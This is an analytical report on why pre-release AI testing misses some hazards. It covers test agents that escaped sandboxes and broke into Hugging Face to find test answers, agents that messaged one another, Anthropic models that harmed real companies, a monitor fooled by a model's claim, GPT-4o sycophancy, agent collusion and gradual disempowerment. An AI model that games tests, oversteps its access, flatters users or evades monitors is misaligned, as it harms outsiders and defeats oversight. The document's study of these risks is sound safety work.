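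Developers also use automated monitors to read the reasoning a model writes while it works. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Anthropic found that a new monitor of this kind would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's written claim that the environment was simulated. The classifiers Anthropic ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the attack.

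### The case against waiting until release

Even a perfect test just before release would come too late for some hazards. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes three ways an unreleased model could harm the public. METR includes its own past work among the efforts that had focused on testing before release.

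The first risk is theft. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without the developer's safeguards. A developer can end the risks of using a model by switching it off, but the weights can be stolen as long as a copy exists. The second risk is misuse by employees, who may have access to a powerful model long before outsiders know about it. The third is loss of control, in which a model pursues goals that nobody intended. It might sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers, and METR points out that this could happen even during training.

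METR compares AI development to research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where developers must take strong security measures long before deployment. It recommends that developers forecast a model's abilities before training it, and at the very least test for dangerous ones before using it widely inside the company. It also recommends better security, monitoring of internal use, and more openness about unreleased models. METR still considers pre-release testing necessary, particularly to guard against misuse by customers.

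Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a research group, made a related argument in February 2023. Under what he calls the product safety model, a company builds a product, evaluates it, then releases it or sends it back for more work. That approach is reasonable for a car, because a faulty brake line poses little danger to the public until the car is on a public road. Korzekwa argues that the approach fails for advanced AI because nobody can yet evaluate a finished system reliably, and because the system could cause serious harm during development.

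As an example of unreliable evaluation, he describes a simulated robot that was trained on human ratings to grasp an object, but instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. His evidence for the second claim was thinner, because in 2023 it came largely from games, small experiments and ordinary computer viruses. He accepted that rules like product safety rules might be part of a good policy, and did not propose a replacement. Three years later, two companies supplied much more direct evidence.

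### Test agents that reached outside systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured the models' ability to attack software. OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards and given them no direct internet access. The models got out of the test environment and then searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the test.

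A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so a rule requiring tests before public release would not have covered it. The behaviour began during training in May, when agents that were supposed to work separately started leaving messages for one another and some reached the internet. One team noticed signs of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who dealt with it did not know about the messages or understand their significance. They fixed the immediate problems and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

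Impossible or very difficult tasks seem to have contributed. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. By sharing discoveries, the agents achieved far more than one could have alone, so scoring each agent separately would have underestimated the danger.

The missing safeguards also mattered. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise computer infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. According to OpenAI, the monitors in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but by then it had studied the incident and made them better at spotting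 such behaviour. Removing safeguards makes a capability test more informative, but also more dangerous to outsiders than the finished product might be.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the exercises had left the internet connected. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took data from a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

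Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the attack. Its first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as severe. Claude did part of that search, so the result depends on how well Claude recognises such behaviour.

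In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behaviour. After studying them further, it blamed the models' recklessness and their tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing the task. These explanations are compatible. Anthropic believes properly sealed environments would have prevented the incidents, and a better-behaved model would also have stopped when it encountered a real company.

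Outside testers face the same hazard. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Korzekwa and METR had described the general hazard before these incidents, and testers could have checked for it. Before an exercise, a tester can ask the model to try to escape under close supervision, inside a second sealed environment. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to do this, to confirm that each task has a solution, and to monitor the runs live. This check should catch an open internet connection, but it is less certain to catch an unknown flaw like the one in OpenAI's case, since OpenAI had also tested its environment.

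### How regulators responded

Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the European Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. On 2 August, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

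OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office's first requests to leading developers covered, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

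People interviewed by Bloomberg said that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission said publicly only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these tests, while Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If those lawyers are right, the Act would not cover harm done by a model that a company is still testing, which is the gap METR and Korzekwa warned about.

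### Earlier products that were dangerous during testing

Like AI, some earlier technologies endangered people before release. The Comet's cabin could have exploded if engineers had tested it with air instead of water, but they knew this in advance, and the danger was confined to the test site.

Other tests harmed people who had no part in them. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted, largely because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox after catching a strain that researchers were studying in her building. In March 2018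 one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona, although a safety driver was at the wheel.

These cases weaken the claim that AI is unique but support METR's comparison with nuclear and pathogen research. The Uber car could hurt only people near it, while fallout and viruses can spread far beyond a test site. An AI agent with internet access can also reach people far away, as Hugging Face discovered.

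Drug testing has a precaution for harms that testers can't predict. In 2006 six healthy volunteers in London received an experimental antibody called TGN1412 in quick succession, and all six suffered multiple organ failure. The experts who reviewed the trial recommended giving such drugs to one volunteer first and waiting before treating the next. AI developers could similarly run one closely supervised agent before starting thousands, though this would not have revealed what OpenAI's agents did once they could share discoveries.

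## Evidence from people using chatbots

A developer can put an agent in a sealed copy of a network and see within hours whether it breaks out. It is much harder to find out in advance what months of conversation do to someone who is lonely or losing touch with reality. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from people who were already using chatbots, although a simple test would have caught some of the problems.

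### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

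The problem arose in training, where OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

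OpenAI also checked the combined update before release. The results were generally good both in offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' unease and released the update.

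OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This hazard was foreseeable by the feasibility test. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that research from 2023 had already found that training on human feedback can encourage sycophancy. OpenAI could also have checked for it easily by giving the old and new versions the same conversations, in which users described bad plans or false beliefs, and counting how often each version agreed. If the rate of agreement had risen from 10% to 20%, about 200 conversations with each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The case therefore resembles thalidomide, which nobody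 had given to pregnant animals, more than a rare side effect.

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because the test measured whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery. Sharma and colleagues later found the same pattern with Anthropic's Claude, where conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs or decisions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

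OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps reveal subtle problems. Use revealed this one within days, but only because the flattery was common and easy to see. OpenAI also said that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. That is a better reason for underestimating the danger, but it doesn't justify having no test. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results look good.

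### Users in distress

Some harms are much rarer than flattery, or take longer to develop. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what percentage of users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
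|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can appear in more than one row, so the numbers cannot be added together. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the shares had stayed the same, the figures would have been about 630,000 for psychosis or mania and 1.35 million for each of the other rows.

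These estimates are uncertain because even a good classifier can flag more false cases than real ones when a condition is rare. Suppose 700 in every million users have psychosis or mania. A classifier that finds 90% of them, but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, would flag 630 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

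Even perfect figures would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed. People also become psychotic or suicidal without chatbots, and OpenAI's figures don't separate this background rate. If ChatGPT had caused one in 20 of the cases of psychosis or mania, it would have harmed 28,000 people. But without those cases the share would have been 0.0665% instead of 0.07%, a difference far too small for such rough estimates to show. Illness may also lead to heavier use, for example if someone in a manic episode can't sleep and talks to a chatbot all night. Others may describe suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT because they want help, and some may get it.

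It is easier to measure how a model replies to such users. OpenAI compiled more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. By its automated grading, an updated GPT-5 followed OpenAI's guidelines in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the August 2025 version. OpenAI chose conversations in which models were likely to fail, so the remaining 8% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The standard is also partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians who graded replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models.

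### Evidence from patients' records

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, started with patients instead of conversations. They searched the medical records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, looking for words related to AI in notes from December 2022 to April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the notes to judge what part a chatbot had played.

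Chatbot use appeared to have worsened psychosis in 28 patients, or 0.013%. In 18 of these cases the chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms, and in only three had it apparently triggered new symptoms in someone previously healthy. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI harmlessly.

Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. If the cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have come after that date. But more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors were probably more likely to ask about them. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o also came later, in April 2025, and lasted only a few days. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot establish causation.

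Their 0.013% is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years. They also suggest that it agrees with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, but those are shares of different things, so the agreement means little.

Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38, or 0.07%, whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse. This rate is about five times Vanderbilt's, but the Danish team also counted harms such as suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, believes many more cases went undetected, because chatbot use appears in the records only if someone writes it down. He also thinks greater awareness among staff explains part of the increase over time. Some patients used chatbots in ways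 that may have helped them, such as trying to understand their symptoms.

Østergaard warned of this hazard in 2023, before GPT-4o existed. He hypothesized that realistic conversations with chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots. The review notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that existing reports cannot show that chatbots cause it. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerability and intensive use combine with a chatbot's sycophancy and factual errors.

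A chatbot's tendency to endorse delusions was a foreseeable part of this hazard. Anyone who took the 2023 warning seriously could have tested for it by posing as a deluded user and counting how often the model agreed. But such a test can't show how many people will become more ill because a chatbot agreed with them.

Chat logs from people who were harmed can make tests of chatbots more realistic. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They volunteered, some after journalists referred them, so the study can't show how common such harm is. *DelusionEval* (2026) turns transcripts from 18 users into 677 conversation histories for testing models, and reports that current chatbots still behave in ways associated with delusional spirals.

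### A month with ChatGPT

A randomised trial can separate the effect of a chatbot from differences between the people who use it. Fang, Liu and colleagues ran one for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

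By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but they also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so either change could have had another cause, such as the holidays. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those free to choose their topics, but also less dependent on the chatbot.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial scores. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required minimum. Someone who went through a breakup in the second week might have become lonelier first and used the chatbot more as a result.

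For a given amount of use, both voices led to slightly less dependence than text. This result is less secure because it adjusts for use, which the voices themselves changed. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can undo the benefit of random assignment.

The trial was also too short to detect slow harms and too small to detect rare ones. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a group of 981 has only about a 50% chance of including at least one such user that week.

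*Living with AI Companions* (2026) studied people who kept using social chatbots and found no significant direct link between later well-being and either intensity of use or use for companionship. The estimate for intensity was −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.09). According to its full title, sustained companionship with AI predicts lower well-being through less contact with other people, and an indirect effect of this kind is still possible. The analysis may also miss some harm because it leaves out people who had stopped using chatbots, perhaps because they felt worse.

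### A week of conversations with Claude

Company logs cover many more people than a trial can. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

The researchers looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": a conversation might lead a user to believe something false, to hand over moral judgements to Claude, or to let Claude make personal decisions. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk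 of false beliefs.

In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are higher, since people may never return to the conversation to say what happened.

At a rate of 0.076%, a developer would need about 3,900 realistic conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one severe case. A developer could easily run that many, but making them realistic is difficult because the persecution cases typically ran to 30 or more exchanges, with users' claims growing more elaborate as Claude agreed with them. Testing with single questions would miss this pattern, no matter how many were used.

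The classifications are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 rated conversations on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe", and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Agreement within one level is a loose standard, since it counts "moderate" as a match for "severe".

Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk appeared to rise, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 that month, but a change in who sent feedback could also explain the rise.

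A company can see these conversations but usually doesn't know what happens to the user afterwards, and hospital staff who treat the user rarely see the conversations. Insurance claims let researchers link a vaccine to a later bowel obstruction, but no study described here links a large population's conversations to its medical records. Bergson and colleagues call for research that includes chat logs. Such research would have to overcome a serious privacy problem, because the conversations contain far more personal information than a vaccination date.

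### Reporting incidents

Public databases of AI incidents collect individual cases of harm. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite counts from Stanford University's AI Index, which rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They consider these figures severe underestimates, which is plausible. They also take the increase as a sign that safety work is falling behind, but the counts alone don't show this. Weekly use of ChatGPT grew by about 80% between April 2025 and February 2026, so incidents could have risen even if chatbots had become safer. Publicity also affects the number of reports, as it does for vaccines.

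Database entries can also overstate a study's findings. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), a partly AI-written entry on the Danish study, treats the study as evidence that chatbots directly led to harm. Aarhus University had stressed that the study did not document a direct causal relationship.

Lawsuits may provide more detailed evidence, because a court may be able to compare a full transcript with a medical history, though only for people who sue. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and that lawyers intended to file more.

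Some laws now require developers to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit starting in January 2027. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

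The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also covers some smaller incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, but not thousands of separate users whose delusions slowly worsen. The EU's definition includes the death of one person or serious harm to one person's health, so a suicide could qualify if the developer hears about it and connects it to the model. Williams and Scurrell consider the thresholds in both laws high, but that description fits California's better than the EU's.

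Drug companies in the United States have a broader duty. They must report, within 15 days, every serious and unexpected reaction they learn of, whether or not they think the drug caused it. Williams and Scurrell consider this system the closest model for tracking slow harms from AI.

Requiring a report for every sign of suicidal planning in a conversation would work badly, because OpenAI's estimates imply that it would have to file more than a million reports a week. Regular statistics, like those American tyre makers have had to send NHTSA since the Firestone recall, would be more useful. If developers published the rate of each kind of harmful reply for every model version, a regulator could at least see whether an update had made harmful replies more common.

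Someone also has to examine the evidence a company already has. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

### Monitoring for unforeseen risks

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from practice in aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

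The frameworks were especially weak on risks that nobody has yet identified. No company committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk before release, and all 12 scored 10% or less on that criterion. Nine also scored 10% or less on having a process to identify new risks after release. Meta and Cohere did best, with 50%. In its framework, Meta described regular exercises to work out new ways its models could cause harm, but did not say how often it would hold them. It also promised to design tests for any new threats it found.

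Slow harms may fall outside these frameworks even after a company has noticed them. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI and Meta with explaining which risks they track, but one of the criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. Emotional dependence that builds over months, and that a user could still overcome, would not qualify.

Stelling and colleagues judged only what the frameworks promised, so a low score doesn't prove that a company isn't monitoring harms. They also assessed Anthropic's framework of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. OpenAI's estimates of emotional attachment show that it does monitor some harms to users, but without a public commitment, outsiders can't tell whether such monitoring will continue. There is also little published work on how to do it well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi,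 Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a wide-ranging review, leaves out monitoring and reporting to keep its scope manageable.

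## AI hazards that many users and many systems create together

A tester can look for a chatbot's harmful replies using one model and one simulated user. But some AI hazards depend on how attackers, employers or other AI systems respond to a model, so testing the model alone can't reveal them. Some may still be foreseeable, as congestion collapse was on the early internet.

### Attackers who adapt

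On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model scan a target and try one attack after another. Security testers had developed these programs for red-teaming. Attackers combined them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

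Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that, according to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new. But the AI programs worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a common database flaw.

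Tests had already shown that AI agents could attack computers. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the UK AI Security Institute mentions its own research, in which agents made rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios. But ability alone doesn't determine how many attacks take place. An attacker who wants money has a reason to try a target if

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what a success would earn and c is the cost of an attempt. Suppose one attempt in 100 succeeds. If an attempt takes $1,000 of a skilled person's time, only targets worth more than $100,000 are worth attacking. If an AI agent can make the same attempt for $1, the threshold falls to $100, which includes almost every business. Cheap delivery made spam profitable in much the same way.

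A low cost also means criminals can afford to keep trying. At $1 an attempt, 300 independent attempts, each with about a 1% chance of success, cost $300 and have a 95% chance of at least one success. A developer could estimate the cost of an attempt before release, but can learn only from actual use how many criminals will adopt the tools, what they will pay for stolen access and how long they will keep trying.

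People had predicted the rise in cyberattacks. In 2025 the NCSC forecast that most groups of attackers would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open models. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. It was harder to tell when the rise had begun. On 3 November experts had still not observed an increase in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise had begun in September.

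Compulsory reporting gave an earlier signal in Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. The country's privacy regulator received 303 reports of unauthorised access in September, about 10 a day, and 830 in the first 16 days of October, about 52 a day, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The figures were public by the end of October.

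These reports don't show how much of the increase AI caused. *Double Trouble* (2026) says only that many of the breaches are thought to have involved AI. The reports are also not independent, because one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers. If each attack led to ten reports, 83 attacks would account for all 830 reports. A breach at one very large provider could also explain much of the jump. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests that breaches through shared suppliers were still a growing problem in December.

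Defenders also adapt, and their response can cause harm. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than 1,000 flaws in one month, according to Martin. Johnson reports that widespread repairs to flaws found by AI seem to have contributed to outages in the United States. If each repair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a particular system, the chance that the system breaks is about 0.5% after 50 repairs and about 10% after 1,000.

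A company can foresee some of these problems by running the attackers' programs and installing the fixes on a copy of its own network. It could estimate the number of attackers by setting up decoy computers and counting the attempts to break in. The NCSC says the current programs are easy to detect but warns that later ones may be harder to detect.

### Models that make the same mistakes

When many institutions rely on a few models, they can make the same mistakes, much as the Morris worm could disable thousands of computers that shared the same software. Suppose the same people apply to ten employers, and each employer interviews a quarter of them. The employers either choose independently or all use the same model.

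| | Ten independent screeners | Ten screeners sharing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants each employer interviews | 25% | 25% |
| Average interviews per applicant | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Applicants with no interview | 5.6% | 75% |
| Applicants with ten interviews | About 1 in a million | 25% |

Suppose ten employers each interview 25% of applicants. If they screen independently, the chance that all ten reject an applicant is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. If they all use the same AI system and it makes the same decision about an applicant every time, the chance is 75%. An audit of any one employer would find the same 25% interview rate in both cases.

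Real employers fall between these extremes, partly because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies.

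Kim and colleagues also had models score real CVs, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with 0.3% if the choices had been independent. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, so error doesn't explain all of the difference.

Models may also agree on a wrong answer simply because it is tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by using other models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Pairs drawn from its 38 models still shared more errors than chance would predict. The paper also measured how similar two models' writing was by how much a compression program could shorten it using patterns common to both. The excess of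 shared errors was about half as large among the least similar pairs as among the most similar. Choosing dissimilar models should therefore reduce shared errors, but it doesn't make the models' errors independent.

Shared errors also reduce the benefit of asking several models the same question. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging those of

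n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. The three models were therefore worth only about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth 2.1. A majority vote can even do worse than one good model. On questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

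*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect among real employers. It used records of 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The pymetrics software, which did not use language models, scored how applicants played online games. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% failed all four screenings. Only about 3% would have failed all four if the decisions had been independent and every position had the average rejection rate of 41.8%.

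This gap could reflect real differences between applicants as well as flaws in the software. Bommasani and colleagues compare it with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent equally attractive fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and the rejections looked independent. Because the applications were equally attractive, even employers who agreed about real applicants might have appeared independent, which makes the comparison weaker evidence against shared software.

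A shared model can also have benefits. If the number of jobs is fixed, an applicant with ten offers can accept only one, and the other nine employers offer their jobs to someone else. In Kim and colleagues' simulations of such a market, successful applicants were more likely to get a job they wanted when every employer used the same model, because they had more offers to choose from.

Some people may still be worse off. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) points out that discrimination against Black applicants in the United States varies greatly between employers, so someone treated unfairly by one company may have a better chance at another. A shared model could instead give every employer the same bias. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses the argument that people shut out in this way could reasonably object if a cheap alternative would reduce exclusion rather than just move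 it to another group.

Researchers can measure shared errors by giving several models the same questions before institutions adopt them. They also need to know which institutions use which models. A single employer can't see that other employers are rejecting the same applicants, and Bommasani and colleagues could see this only because pymetrics gave them its records. Regulators could require similar access from companies that supply screening software to many employers.

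### Agents that react to one another

AI agents that respond to one another can cause harm even if each works as intended. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes conflict from miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals fail to work together, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate at other people's expense. It also covers conditions that can contribute to these failures, such as network effects and destabilising dynamics.

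A feedback loop is one such dynamic, and very simple software can create one. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were using programs to price the same biology book. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the competitor's, and the other set its price at 1.2706 times the first seller's. Each round of updates multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

and the book eventually cost more than $23 million. Starting from $100, that would take about 52 rounds. Tested against a competitor with a fixed price, either program would have changed its price once and then stopped. A simulation with both programs would have exposed the loop immediately, but neither seller had a copy of the other's.

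Agents can also coordinate without being told to. In a 2024 experiment, economists at Harvard and Penn State had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing companies over 300 rounds. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, although their instructions did not mention collusion. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went.

Something similar may have happened at German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Economists found that in areas with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only if every station adopted the software. They inferred which stations used it from changes in their pricing, so the finding is less certain than one from a controlled experiment. If it is right, a trial at one station would have shown no harm to customers.

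The agents OpenAI was testing in 2026 also unexpectedly began to cooperate by leaving messages for one another. Developers can look for such behaviour by running agents together, and *Colosseum* (2026) proposes a way to audit groups of agents for collusion. But the number of combinations grows quickly. A hundred kinds of agent can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and new versions may behave differently.

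Stock markets use a precaution that doesn't require anyone to predict which combination will fail. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down sharply and back up within about half an hour. Exchanges then introduced rules that pause trading in a share if its price moves too far too quickly. A marketplace for AI agents could set similar limits on sudden changes in prices or the number of transactions.

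### Gradual disempowerment

Automatic limits work for sudden changes, but they would not detect a change that takes decades. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any sudden takeover by AI:

1. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
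2. As AI becomes better or cheaper at this work, organisations need people less. Those that continue to rely on people may lose to competitors, so few can afford to refuse AI on their own.
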